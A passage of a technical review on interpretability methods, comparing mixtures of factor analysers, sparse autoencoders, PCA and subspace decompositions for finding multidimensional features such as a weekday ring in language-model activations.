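| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

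A mixture with 1,000 components does about as well as K-means with 32,000 centroids, or better, while storing only about a third as many vectors. This is good evidence that the variation around a centroid is concentrated in some directions, but weaker evidence that each region needs its own subspace, because adding one shared ten-dimensional subspace to all the centroids would also beat plain K-means.

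With equal numbers of clusters, the mixture's error is 25% to 32% lower than K-means', excluding Llama's layer 8, where the errors are rounded too coarsely to compare. The ten-dimensional subspaces therefore account for only about a quarter to a third of the spread around the centroids. Some of the rest is surely noise, but superposition would also leave much of the spread unexplained, since 20 active two-dimensional features need 40 dimensions.

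Shafran and colleagues' results include two exceptions to their statement that the SAEs had the lower error in every setting. At Gemma's layer 18, the largest mixture has slightly lower error than the SAE, and at Llama's layer 8, even 1,000 plain centroids have less than a third of the SAE's error. The second result is so odd that a fault in that SAE, or in how they ran it, seems a more likely explanation than K-means being better.

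### Narrow and broad components

To find out what the components represent, Shafran and colleagues sampled 50 from each mixture, 600 in all. GPT-5-mini read 25 high-likelihood contexts for each component and labelled the component narrow if the contexts shared a token or fixed phrase, or broad if they shared a theme. It then read the 12 most extreme contexts at each end of each loading and labelled the pattern semantic if it depended on meaning, or syntactic if it depended on form, such as punctuation or capital letters.

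Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token, while Llama's cluster mainly by theme. As the number of components grows, narrow components make up a larger share of Gemma's mixture, but most of Llama's are still broad at 32,000 components. In both models, narrow components have relatively more syntactic loadings and broad ones have relatively more semantic loadings. Larger mixtures also have more semantic loadings overall in both models.

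One narrow component in Llama centres on the word "National". Pushing the model towards the centroid promotes continuations such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum". The component's first three loadings promote historic registers, sports leagues, and committees and commissions. A broad component covers film and television genres, with loadings for fantasy, sitcoms, and detective and spy stories.

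A narrow component isolates a single token type automatically, as a researcher might do by hand, and has the same limitation. It could capture nesting depth if depth is among the ten strongest directions at the opening bracket, but it probably could not capture the weekday ring. In a model like Gemma, where tokens determine the clusters, each day could easily end up with its own component.

There is reason for some caution about the semantic and syntactic labels. Three people agreed perfectly on which of 29 components were broad or narrow, but their average agreement on the loadings was only 0.29 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5-mini's labels matched theirs somewhat better than theirs matched one another's.

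There is also a mathematical problem with reading loadings one at a time. For any rotation $Q$,

$$(W_kQ)(W_kQ)^{\top} = W_kW_k^{\top},$$

so rotating the loadings changes neither the covariance nor the likelihood. The data determine the subspace but not the axes within it. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this and present their loading examples as qualitative evidence. Still, both GPT-5-mini and the human annotators rarely chose the option "no pattern", even though the axes were arbitrary. Perhaps most directions in these subspaces are meaningful, or perhaps a reader can find a theme in almost any 12 extreme examples. The same exercise with random directions would help to settle it.

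### Isolating variables on RAVEL and MCQA

A stricter test is whether the components contain variables the model uses. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes in the right way. Shafran and colleagues used its RAVEL tasks, about a place's continent, country and language, and its MCQA task, about the position of the answer in a list of multiple-choice options.

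They kept the mixture's centroids and loadings as a fixed set of candidates and used labelled examples to learn which of them to swap. This selection procedure is called desiderata-based masking (DBM), and the benchmark also applies it to SAE latents. On its own, DBM selects among the activation's original coordinates. DAS, the strongest supervised method, uses labels to learn the subspace itself. The scores are percentages of successful interventions:

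| | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
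| Llama: MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the SAE on all eight tasks and PCA on seven. Although it learned its candidates without labels, it also slightly outscores DAS on continents in both models.

These scores come from small mixtures that Shafran and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own prompts, separately at every layer, rather than from the twelve large mixtures. The RAVEL mixtures had 25 or 50 components and the MCQA mixtures had 100 or 250, with 10 to 50 loadings each, and the scores are for the best combination of settings. Training on a narrow family of prompts is a form of conditioning, which may account for as much of the lead over SAEs trained on general text as the mixture does.

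Shafran and colleagues ran two further experiments to test which parts of the mixture matter. When they allowed only centroids as candidates in Gemma, the RAVEL scores barely changed (86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country), but MCQA fell from 80% to 39%. A single factor analyser, which has one subspace and no regions, matched the mixture on RAVEL but not on MCQA.

On RAVEL, then, either the regions or one shared subspace is enough to score well, so the high scores there are not evidence for local subspaces. The MCQA result is the best evidence in the paper that local subspaces contain something the model uses, but even there the practical gain is small. PCA, which also uses a single subspace, comes within about two points of the mixture in Gemma and beats it by almost four in Llama.

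### Steering and the interpretability score

Shafran and colleagues also compared how well centroids and SAE latents steer a model's output. To steer with a centroid $\mu_k$, they moved the activation $x$ part of the way towards it, replacing $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k$. For an SAE latent, they added a multiple of its decoder direction. They also steered by adding a multiple of a difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation of texts with a concept minus the average of texts without it.

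The experiment tested 250 randomly chosen centroids or latents per layer at 15 strengths, sampling eight continuations of the prompt "I think that" at each strength. GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength. The centroids roughly doubled the median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. The scores rose because the text expressed the concept more strongly, although it was somewhat less fluent. Adding components did not consistently improve the results.

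The method of intervention has a large effect. In a preliminary comparison at Gemma's layer 18, with 100 centroids and 100 latents, the mean scores were:

| | Moving towards the vector | Adding the vector |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centroids | 0.24 | 0.124 |
| SAE latents | 0.177 | 0.195 |

The main test fairly used the better intervention for each method. But the difference between 0.24 and 0.195 is only about 1.5 standard errors, if the reported spreads of about 0.2 are standard deviations. The scored test also used only the centroids, not the subspaces, so it measures much the same thing as steering with K-means would.

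The most striking number in the paper is the interpretability fraction. It writes a reconstruction as a sum of vectors $v_i$ and measures how much of their total length belongs to vectors that a judge found interpretable:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The average score was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs, based on 50 activations for each method. However, the mixture's sum has two terms per activation, while the SAE's has one for every active latent. Two terms are easier to interpret than many, but they make fewer distinctions. The mixtures in this comparison, which had 8,000 components, also had a higher reconstruction error than the SAEs at three of the four layers, and the score does not measure what a reconstruction leaves out.

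The judges and their criteria also differed. For the mixture's local offset, graduate students checked whether the activation's ten nearest neighbours in the subspace shared a concept that the ten farthest points lacked. For the SAE, a language model checked whether a published description of each latent related to the context, so a bad description could make a sensible latent count as uninterpretable.

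Long vectors also dominate the score. Every centroid includes any offset that all activations share, which an SAE can keep in its constant term, outside the sum. If the centroid is three times as long as the local offset and the judge accepts the centroid, the fraction is at least 0.75 even when the local offset means nothing. The result shows that people can usually tell what a region is about and where an activation lies in it, but not that mixtures are three times as interpretable as SAEs.

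### Why a ring may end up in pieces

None of these tests measures whether a component contains a whole multidimensional feature. The training objective is a reason to expect that many components don't.

Suppose that the seven weekdays are equally common points on a ring of radius $r$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. One component can lay its plane over the entire ring, with variance $r^2/2 + \sigma^2$ along each axis. Alternatively, seven components can put a centroid on each day. If the noise doesn't blur the days together, the seven components raise the average log-likelihood of a weekday token by

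$$\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big) - \log 7.$$

This is positive when $r$ exceeds about $3.5\sigma$, and at $r = 10\sigma$ each weekday token becomes about seven times as likely. Breaking up the ring therefore improves the objective more when the ring is clearer.

A shortage of components helps keep the weekday ring whole, because the six extra components needed to give each day its own might be more useful elsewhere. If components again follow token frequency, and one token in 5,000 is a weekday, the mixture with 1,000 components has only a fifth of a component for the whole week, so the weekdays would have to share one with other words. The mixture with 32,000 has about six, almost one per day. The middle size has between one and two, and would have the best chance of keeping the ring whole. Frequency is only a rough guide to where components go, but this estimate suggests that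 a search of this kind would need to try several sizes.

A continuous curve has the same problem. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* describes a mixture as approximating a curved manifold with locally linear pieces. A good density model should do this, but someone looking for the manifold finds many short segments instead.

Shafran and colleagues found concepts spread over neighbouring components. In Llama, for example, components for happiness, surprise and other emotions lie close together. They had a language model compare each of 670 components with three nearby ones, and 61% shared a theme with at least one of them. They told the model to count themes that were clearly related "even if a bit different", so matching components are not always fragments of the same feature. Two neighbouring components about sport, for instance, could represent distinct features.

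The components therefore still have to be grouped after clustering, as SAE latents do. Shafran and colleagues link each component to those with the nearest centroids and explore the graph outwards from a chosen starting point. This could reassemble a weekday ring, depending on what else varies. In the earlier example of seven days and 20 topics, adjacent days in one topic are about $0.87r$ apart, and the same day in two topics is about $1.41s$ apart, where $s$ is the length of a topic vector. The graph links the days of one topic first only if $r$ is less than about $1.6s$. The graph also ignores the components' subspaces. These could be useful evidence, because segments of one ring should have loadings and centroid differences in a common plane.

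A later benchmark gives some idea of what fragmentation might cost. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, tested methods on concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. For MFA, they took the single component most associated with the concept, sampled points from its subspace and moved the model's activations towards them. The score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of four ratings: concept, fluency, following the prompt, and diversity, meaning how evenly the outputs cover the concept's values. For days of the week, three of the methods scored as follows:

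| | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA, one component | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| SAE, best latents | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| PCA | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |

A single component did better than the SAE latents in three of the four models, but not in Llama. This suggests that a single component often covers more than one day. A component that produced only one day would score near zero because it would have no diversity, but a badly chosen component would score just as poorly.

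PCA was better everywhere, but Appapogu and colleagues gave it an important advantage by running it on activations from sentences about to name a day, whereas the mixture learned from The Pile. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of conditioning on such sentences than for PCA itself. The activations also came from the token before the day's name, so the test concerns how a model prepares to name a day, which may not involve the same ring as at the weekday tokens.

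### What shares the ten dimensions

Even an unbroken component may contain more than one feature. Shafran and colleagues don't report testing for irreducibility, and they don't describe a ring of weekdays or anything else. Some of their examples look reducible. A component in Gemma for the word "developing" has one loading for developing symptoms, another for developing countries and a third for drug development. A writer normally means only one of these at a time, so these parts probably never occur together. Engels and colleagues' separability and mixture indices would be easy to compute on a component's coordinates, and the twelve trained mixtures are public.

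The fixed rank of ten makes such mixing likely. Any direction that explains variance raises the likelihood, so if a two-dimensional feature is the only one of its kind in a region, the other eight loadings will go to whatever else varies there. A feature with more than ten dimensions will lose some of them. Real features probably vary widely in how many dimensions they have. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), which experimented with multidimensional latents in Qwen 3.5, found that five dimensions were enough for most latents of one kind, while those of another kind consistently needed many.

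Raising the rank would capture more of the variation around each centroid but would put even more features into the same subspace. Lowering it would keep only the strongest directions, which are unlikely to include a rare or faint ring. The alternative is to remove some of the competing variation before fitting the subspaces.

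## Subtracting the autoencoder's reconstruction before clustering

An SAE can remove competing variation in two ways, leaving either the SAE error or a partial residual. Both could be called "residuals", but they suit different searches.

### Two subtractions

Subtracting the full reconstruction gives the SAE error,

$$e(x) = x - b - \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j.$$

The partial residual keeps the contributions of a chosen group of latents $G$, such as those for the weekdays:

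$$r_G(x) = x - b - \sum_{j \notin G} a_j(x)\,d_j = e(x) + \sum_{j \in G} a_j(x)\,d_j.$$

Engels and colleagues plotted the last sum for each cluster of latents. Adding the SAE error to this sum restores any part of the group's feature that the SAE lost, but also brings back the SAE's errors on every other feature. If the researcher selects tokens by type, $r_G$ also covers weekday tokens on which no latent in the group fired, which those plots omit.

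Computing a partial residual requires first choosing a group of latents, usually by clustering them, so using one refines latent clustering instead of replacing it. The SAE error can be computed without a group.

A better SAE leaves less error to search, but its partial residual isolates the group's feature more cleanly. If the SAE were perfect, there would be no error, and the partial residual would contain only that feature.

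### Seven directions on one circle

Suppose that a feature lies on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and that the dictionary has seven decoder directions evenly spaced around it. Only the nearest latent fires at each point, with a strength equal to the point's projection onto its direction. If the angle between the point and that direction is $\varphi$, the latent reproduces a length of $\cos\varphi$ and leaves out a perpendicular piece of length $|\sin\varphi|$. For points spread uniformly around the circle, the average squared length of that piece is

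$$\frac{7}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/7}^{\pi/7} \sin^2\varphi \; d\varphi = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/7)}{4\pi/7} \approx 0.064.$$

The SAE error therefore keeps about 6.4% of the feature's variance. The partial residual for the group of seven latents keeps all of it.

If the feature has only seven values, and each lies exactly on one of the SAE's directions, the SAE error contains none of the feature. This may be close to the real case, because Engels and colleagues found the weekdays at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. Only values between the days would leave anything in the error, and a point halfway between two days would leave 19% of its squared length.

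These figures hold only when one latent fires at a time. When Engels and colleagues trained a toy SAE with ten latents on a single circle, the latents' directions spread out around the circle, and only some of the latents fired on each point. If two neighbouring latents can fire together, even a uniform ring disappears from the reconstruction error.

The 6.4% that remains in the one-latent case has a misleading shape. Each latent leaves a straight segment through the origin, perpendicular to its own direction, and the seven segments form a star in the plane of the original circle. If each latent always fired at the same strength, the pieces would instead be short arcs with about the same total variance. Someone clustering SAE error could easily mistake the star for a new feature, because it lies in a plane and is absent from the SAE's reconstruction. With a clustering method that fits lines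 instead of planes, they could even count seven new features.

The irreducibility tests would not reveal the mistake. The star's two coordinates are far from independent, because almost any value of one leaves at most seven possible values for the other. The best-placed band in the $\epsilon$-mixture index contains about 20% of the star's points, compared with 29% for a perfect weekday heptagon, so by that measure the leftovers look more like an irreducible feature than the weekdays do.

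Comparing the star with the SAE's dictionary would show that it comes from seven latents the SAE already has. Their decoder directions all lie in the plane of the star, and each segment appears only on tokens where one particular latent fires. A feature that the SAE had missed should have neither property.

The group's reconstruction can also be misleading without the error. It moves every point on the circle to the nearest of seven rays, at a distance of 0.90 to 1 from the centre, so a continuous quantity would look like seven separate categories. Weekday tokens should form separate clumps anyway, since there are only seven names, but temperature or position in a line should not. Adding the error back restores the continuous circle.

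The two subtractions also differ in how faint a ring they can reveal. Suppose the SAE removes three quarters of the background variance and the rest is spread evenly over all directions. By the detection rule for PCA, the smallest detectable radius is then half as large in the partial residual, where the ring is intact, as in the raw activations. In the SAE error it is roughly twice as large as in the raw activations, because the ring has lost far more of its variance than the background has. Subtracting the full reconstruction is therefore worse than subtracting nothing for detecting a feature that the dictionary already covers.

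### What SAE error contains

For features that the dictionary doesn't cover, the question is how much of the SAE error consists of them. Joshua Engels took this up with two other researchers in October 2024. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the SAE error from the activation, which splits the error into two parts:

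$$e(x) = Bx + n(x).$$

Here $Bx$ is the linear error and $n(x)$ the nonlinear error. On activations held out from fitting, the linear error accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They had expected much less, and took the result to mean that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large subspaces.

They propose that SAE error has three ingredients:

- features for which the dictionary has no latents;
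- a dense component that does not fit in any low-dimensional subspace, such as noise;
- mistakes that the SAE introduces when it reconstructs the features it does have.

They expect missed features and the dense component to be mostly in the linear error, and the SAE's own mistakes mostly in the nonlinear error. They reason that a missed feature is still in the activation, so a matrix can pick it out if the feature is nearly perpendicular to everything else. The SAE's mistakes depend on which latents fire, and no matrix can reproduce that dependence.

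The seven-direction example fits this account. The best linear prediction of the star is a copy of the original circle, shrunk to 6.4% of its radius, and it accounts for only 6.4% of the star's variance. The other 94% is nonlinear error, so searching only the linear error would avoid most leftovers of this kind.

However, the linear error is a linear map of the activation, so clustering it is equivalent to clustering whole activations after giving more weight to what the SAE reconstructs poorly. If the SAE missed many features, those features will still overlap, and each token will still contain several of them.

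Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested their interpretation on artificial activations. They took SAE reconstructions as the true activations, hid some of the latents to imitate missed features, and added known amounts of noise to imitate the dense component and the introduced mistakes. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise that imitated it, and their estimate of the introduced mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with its noise. But the method failed when they built the activations from 100,000 random directions instead of SAE latents. It therefore depends on some property of the SAE's latents that random vectors lack, though they were not certain which.

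For a more direct test, they trained separate new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 16,000 latents. The two parts were about equal in size. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear error and 59% in the nonlinear error. Latents from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict their firing from a description.

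These differences are in the expected direction but small. If the nonlinear error contained almost no features, a sparse dictionary should do much worse on it. The 46% and 41% that the new SAEs explained are also hard to interpret, since a dictionary can reproduce some of the variance in structured noise. Training another SAE on Gaussian noise with the same covariance would give a useful baseline.

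In the example, doubling the number of directions cuts the leftover variance to about a quarter, so if the nonlinear error were mostly fragments like the star, it should shrink as dictionaries grow. But in the middle layers, it stayed about the same when the number of active latents per token was fixed. Fragments of multidimensional features are therefore unlikely to make up most of the nonlinear error, unless larger dictionaries use their extra latents for other things.

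The linear error did shrink as dictionaries grew, which is what one would expect if larger dictionaries learn features that smaller ones missed. Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the share of variance that SAEs of width $m$ leave unexplained at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

$$0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317}.$$

This comes to 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. If the part that declines with width consists of missed features, they account for 40% of the smaller SAE's error and 15% of the larger one's. These shares are rough, because the constant 0.186 is an extrapolation to dictionaries larger than any in the data. But they suggest that a small SAE leaves more features to find, though a larger SAE could find many of them without clustering activations.

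Some features may be missing because the SAE's training text rarely contained them. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They compared these with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance, and a linear map could predict less of their remaining error. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the medical SAEs had learned linear structure that the general ones missed.

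Training the SAE on filtered text applies the conditioning to the SAE instead of the clustering. This would help with a partial residual, because the SAE should remove more of the background. But it would hurt a search of the SAE error, because the SAE is more likely to have learned the feature the researcher hopes to find there. The medical data also contain many exam questions in a uniform format, so part of the gain may come from the format rather than the medical content.

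Shi and colleagues, in their September 2026 review, treat the dense component as a proposed explanation because nobody has identified its features in a trained model. They also list several ways fitting an SAE creates error. One is that the SAE approximates a curved feature with several straight directions, as in the seven-direction example. Another is shrinkage, where a penalty on the latents' summed strengths makes them fire too weakly even when their directions are right.

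If shrinkage makes every weekday latent 10% too weak, the SAE error contains a complete copy of the weekday heptagon, with a tenth of the original radius and 1% of the variance. This copy would look like a new ring, although the dictionary already has latents for it. O'Neill and colleagues found almost no shrinkage in Gemma Scope or in their own SAEs, so this is mainly a danger with older designs.

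SAE error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels, Smith and Tegmark replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with SAE reconstructions, adding back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error improved predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. Losing the nonlinear part therefore makes predictions worse, even if it contains few new features.

### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

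A filter on token type cannot remove variables that are active everywhere, such as a token's distance from the start of the text. SAEs represent some of these variables with dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that such latents were training artifacts, in which case subtracting them would not remove any real variables.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from every activation at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had hardly any dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents did not have this effect. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the residual stream.

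These differ from the dense component that Engels, Smith and Tegmark propose, which is activity spread over too many directions for a sparse dictionary to reproduce. An SAE can learn a direction that is active on many tokens if there are only a few such directions.

Sun and colleagues found dense latents that track position in a sentence, paragraph or text. Others separate content words from the rest, affect how certain the model's prediction is, or promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Each of these kinds could make weekday tokens vary in ways unrelated to the day. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, so nobody knows what subtracting them all would remove.

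Some latents in the middle layers seem to mark whichever idea is current in a particular text, which could make them especially confusing in a cluster plot. In one pair, the first latent fired on facts about a casino in one document and on healthcare in another, while the second fired on the search for a buyer in the first document and on a press conference in the other. The researchers steered the model along such directions and had a language model judge which latent's examples each continuation matched. For the 11 best pairs, it rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a direction could split a filtered set of activations into groups that have no consistent meaning across documents.

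Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, because a latent's strength can't be negative and it takes two to represent a line through the origin. If the chosen group contains only one latent of a pair, the partial residual keeps one half of the line and loses most of the other. Clustering latents by cosine similarity makes this mistake likely, because it doesn't link opposite latents.

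Removing the whole subspace, as Sun and colleagues did, avoids the problem because it treats both halves alike. If the columns of $P$ are an orthonormal basis for the subspace, the operation is

$$x \mapsto x - PP^{\top}x.$$

This also removes the part of every other feature that overlaps with the subspace. Layer 25 has about 100 dense latents, and an activation has 2,304 coordinates, so a ring in a random plane would lose only about 4% of its variance on average, or less if many of the dense latents form pairs. That loss is acceptable if the dense variables account for a large share of the background.

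### Subtracting known variables by regression

A researcher who knows which variables obscure a feature can subtract their contributions without an SAE. Engels and colleagues did this with their weekday-arithmetic prompts for Mistral 7B, to study how the model represents the answer at the last token. The first two principal components showed no obvious circle of answers, because the activation also encoded the starting day and the number of days to add.

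They fitted a linear regression that predicts the activation from the day and the duration, with a separate term for each of the seven days and seven durations. They then subtracted the prediction and ran PCA on the remainder. At layer 25, the answers formed a very clear circle.

The design of the prompts helps to explain why this worked so well. Write the activation for starting day $\alpha$ and duration $\beta$ as

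$$x_{\alpha\beta} = u_\alpha + v_\beta + w_{\alpha+\beta} + \text{noise},$$

where $w$ represents the answer and the sum $\alpha+\beta$ wraps around after seven. The 49 prompts cover every combination of day and duration. On this complete grid, the regression's remainder is

$$x_{\alpha\beta} - \bar{x}_{\alpha\cdot} - \bar{x}_{\cdot\beta} + \bar{x},$$

where the bars denote averages over one duration per column, one day per row and all 49 prompts. In symbols, $\bar{x}_{\alpha\cdot}$ averages over durations, $\bar{x}_{\cdot\beta}$ averages over starting days, and $\bar{x}$ averages over everything. This removes $u$ and $v$ completely. Each answer occurs exactly once for every starting day and once for every duration, so the answer's contribution to each of these averages is the same constant vector. The circle of answers therefore survives intact.

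Subtracting an SAE's reconstruction is not guaranteed to leave the circle intact. If the SAE had latents for the answers, subtracting its full reconstruction would remove much of the circle as well. Regression also works less well on ordinary text than on the grid of prompts. If sports articles mention Saturday more often than other days, a regression on topic will subtract part of the weekday feature too.

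Regression needs labels for the variables being removed but not for the one being sought, so Engels and colleagues could search step by step. After each regression, they coloured a grid of starting days and durations by the three leading components of the remainder. Horizontal, vertical or diagonal stripes showed whether the remainder depended mainly on the starting day, the duration or the answer. They then added a suitable term to the regression and repeated it. The procedure works for two variables with seven values each, but it would be hard to extend to natural text, where nobody has a full list of what varies.

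### The missing experiment

The answer circle is a good demonstration of conditioning and subtraction together, but PCA was enough to find it because only one strong structure remained. Several other experiments also include part of the recipe:

| Experiment | Conditioning | Subtraction | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues, answer circle | weekday prompts | regression on day and duration | PCA |
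| Engels, Smith and Tegmark | none | full SAE reconstruction | new SAEs |
| Sun and colleagues | none | subspace of dense latents | new SAE |
| Shafran and colleagues, benchmark mixtures | task prompts | none | mixture of local subspaces |
| Rumbelow, secret words | two fixed tokens | none | nearest exemplar |

None of them conditions the activations, subtracts an SAE's contributions and then clusters the remainder into subspaces, so the case for the full method rests on evidence for its separate steps.

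The method can be tested on a known feature. The partial residual for a group of latents is exactly the error the SAE would have if that group were deleted from its dictionary and the other latents' strengths stayed the same. A researcher could therefore delete the weekday latents from Mistral's SAE, keep only tokens that are date words, and run K-subspaces on the reduced SAE's error. If the method can't recover a ring that is certainly there, it has little chance of finding fainter ones. Success would be weaker evidence, because the SAE had already learned this ring, and the features it missed may be rarer or harder to separate.

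## Learning a set of subspaces directly from activations

Clustering assigns each activation to a single group, so it needs conditioning and subtraction first. Dividing the activation space into subspaces removes that requirement, because every activation has a position in every subspace. For example, a weekday token in a sports report can have a position in one subspace that depends on the day and a position in another that depends on the topic. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divided the activation spaces of GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B this way without labels.

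### Neighbour distance minimisation

The method assumes that a model groups together features that exclude each other. Features that never occur together, such as the possible values of the previous token, can overlap in a small subspace with little interference. Features that often occur together would interfere if they overlapped, so the model should keep them perpendicular. Each group of mutually exclusive features then has its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others.

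A three-dimensional example shows how to find these subspaces. Suppose three mutually exclusive features have directions in the horizontal plane, two others lie along the vertical axis, and each activation is the sum of one feature from each group. Seen from above, the activations fall on three lines, so each has close neighbours, but seen from the side they fill a plane and lie further apart. The correct division of the space brings neighbours closest together.

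To apply this to a real model, Huang and Hahn rotate the activations with an orthogonal matrix $R$ and cut the rotated coordinates into $S$ blocks. Writing $(Rx)^{(s)}$ for the coordinates in block $s$, they choose $R$ by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{R^{\top}R = I}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{m \neq n} \big\lVert (Rx_n)^{(s)} - (Rx_m)^{(s)} \big\rVert.$$

An activation can have a different nearest neighbour in each block. In one block, the activation for "Tuesday" in a sports report might be closest to the activation for "Tuesday" in a recipe, while in another it might be closest to the activation for "Friday" in a different sports report.

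The objective also has a looser justification from information theory. The total correlation of the blocks,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(X_s) - H(X_1, \dots, X_S),$$

measures how far they are from being independent. Rotation doesn't change the last term, and the entropy $H(X_s)$ of a block tends to fall as neighbours get closer, so reducing the distances should make the blocks more independent.

Huang and Hahn compare their groups to the irreducible features of Engels and colleagues, but the two definitions conflict. A group of mutually exclusive directions is reducible by the latter definition, because it splits into parts that never occur together. A learned subspace may therefore contain a ring, a collection of unrelated directions, or both.

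The assumption that subspaces are perpendicular is also weakest for rare features. In a toy model that compressed two groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions, the groups occupied perpendicular subspaces when each was active 75% of the time, and the method recovered both. When each was active only 25% of the time, the subspaces were less perpendicular, because the groups were rarely active together and so interfered less. If weekdays appear on one token in 5,000, training puts little pressure on a model to give them a perpendicular plane.

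### Merging blocks

The number of blocks and their sizes can't be found by gradient descent, so Huang and Hahn start with many small blocks and merge those that remain dependent. In GPT-2 they begin with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions. After an initial period of training, they regularly estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks and divide it by the pair's total dimension:

$$\frac{I(X_a; X_b)}{d_a + d_b}.$$

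The method merges the pairs with the highest values above a threshold, up to three pairs at first, and then continues training. The process stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. With the best settings, 11 to 13 blocks remained in each of four layers.

Since blocks can merge but never split, none has fewer than 32 dimensions. A two-dimensional weekday ring would therefore have to share its block with other information. Huang and Hahn say that variables with few values, such as sentiment, probably occupy much smaller subspaces than their method can isolate.

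To interpret a block, they take one activation and search about 1.2 million others for those that point in nearly the same direction within that block. They then look for what their contexts have in common. For the word "a" in a passage about software licences, the search returned other occurrences of "a" in one block, tokens preceded by "under" in a second, tokens at about the same position in the text in a third, and passages about licences and permissions in a fourth. The blocks had the same roles for other tokens.

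After GPT-2's fifth layer, the 11 blocks divide up the 768 dimensions as follows:

| Information | Blocks | Total dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Current token and its immediate context | 5 | 512 |
| Repetition of the current token | 1 | 64 |
| Previous token | 1 | 64 |
| Position in the text | 1 | 32 |
| Topic | 1 | 32 |
| Unclear | 2 | 64 |

Some blocks don't have a single clear role. The repetition block encodes the current token when nothing has been repeated, and Huang and Hahn suspect that it may combine two subspaces. In one of the unclear blocks, almost all activations point in a similar direction and differ mainly in length. A similar block in the ninth layer had the largest effect in one of their causal tests, so a block can be important to the model's computation even if nobody can interpret it. In the tenth layer, four of the 13 blocks remained unclear.

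Two thirds of the fifth layer's space encodes the current token and its neighbours, and the weekday ring is probably in that part. The two approaches could therefore be combined by running subspace clustering on activations projected onto a single block. If topic and position are in other blocks, they can no longer split the Monday activations into many clusters. Huang and Hahn expect that an SAE with one active latent, trained inside a block, would learn cluster centres, but they did not train one.

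### Patching blocks in known circuits

Huang and Hahn ran a causal test on two tasks that other researchers had already traced through GPT-2. In the first, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Four tests target information the model uses along the way, such as which name is repeated and where it first appears. In the second, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

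For each block, they replaced its part of the activation with the corresponding part from an altered prompt, and measured how far the correct answer lost ground. If one block contains the variable, replacing that block should have a large effect and replacing the others should have little. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{a=1}^{S} \sum_{b=1}^{S} |\Delta_a - \Delta_b|}{2S \sum_{a=1}^{S} \Delta_a},$$

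where $\Delta_a$ is the effect of replacing block $a$. It is 0 when all blocks have the same effect and $1 - 1/S$ when one block has all of it. They regard values above 0.6 as good. A single huge block could score well by containing everything, so they also computed the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's dimension, and again after dividing it by the block's variance.

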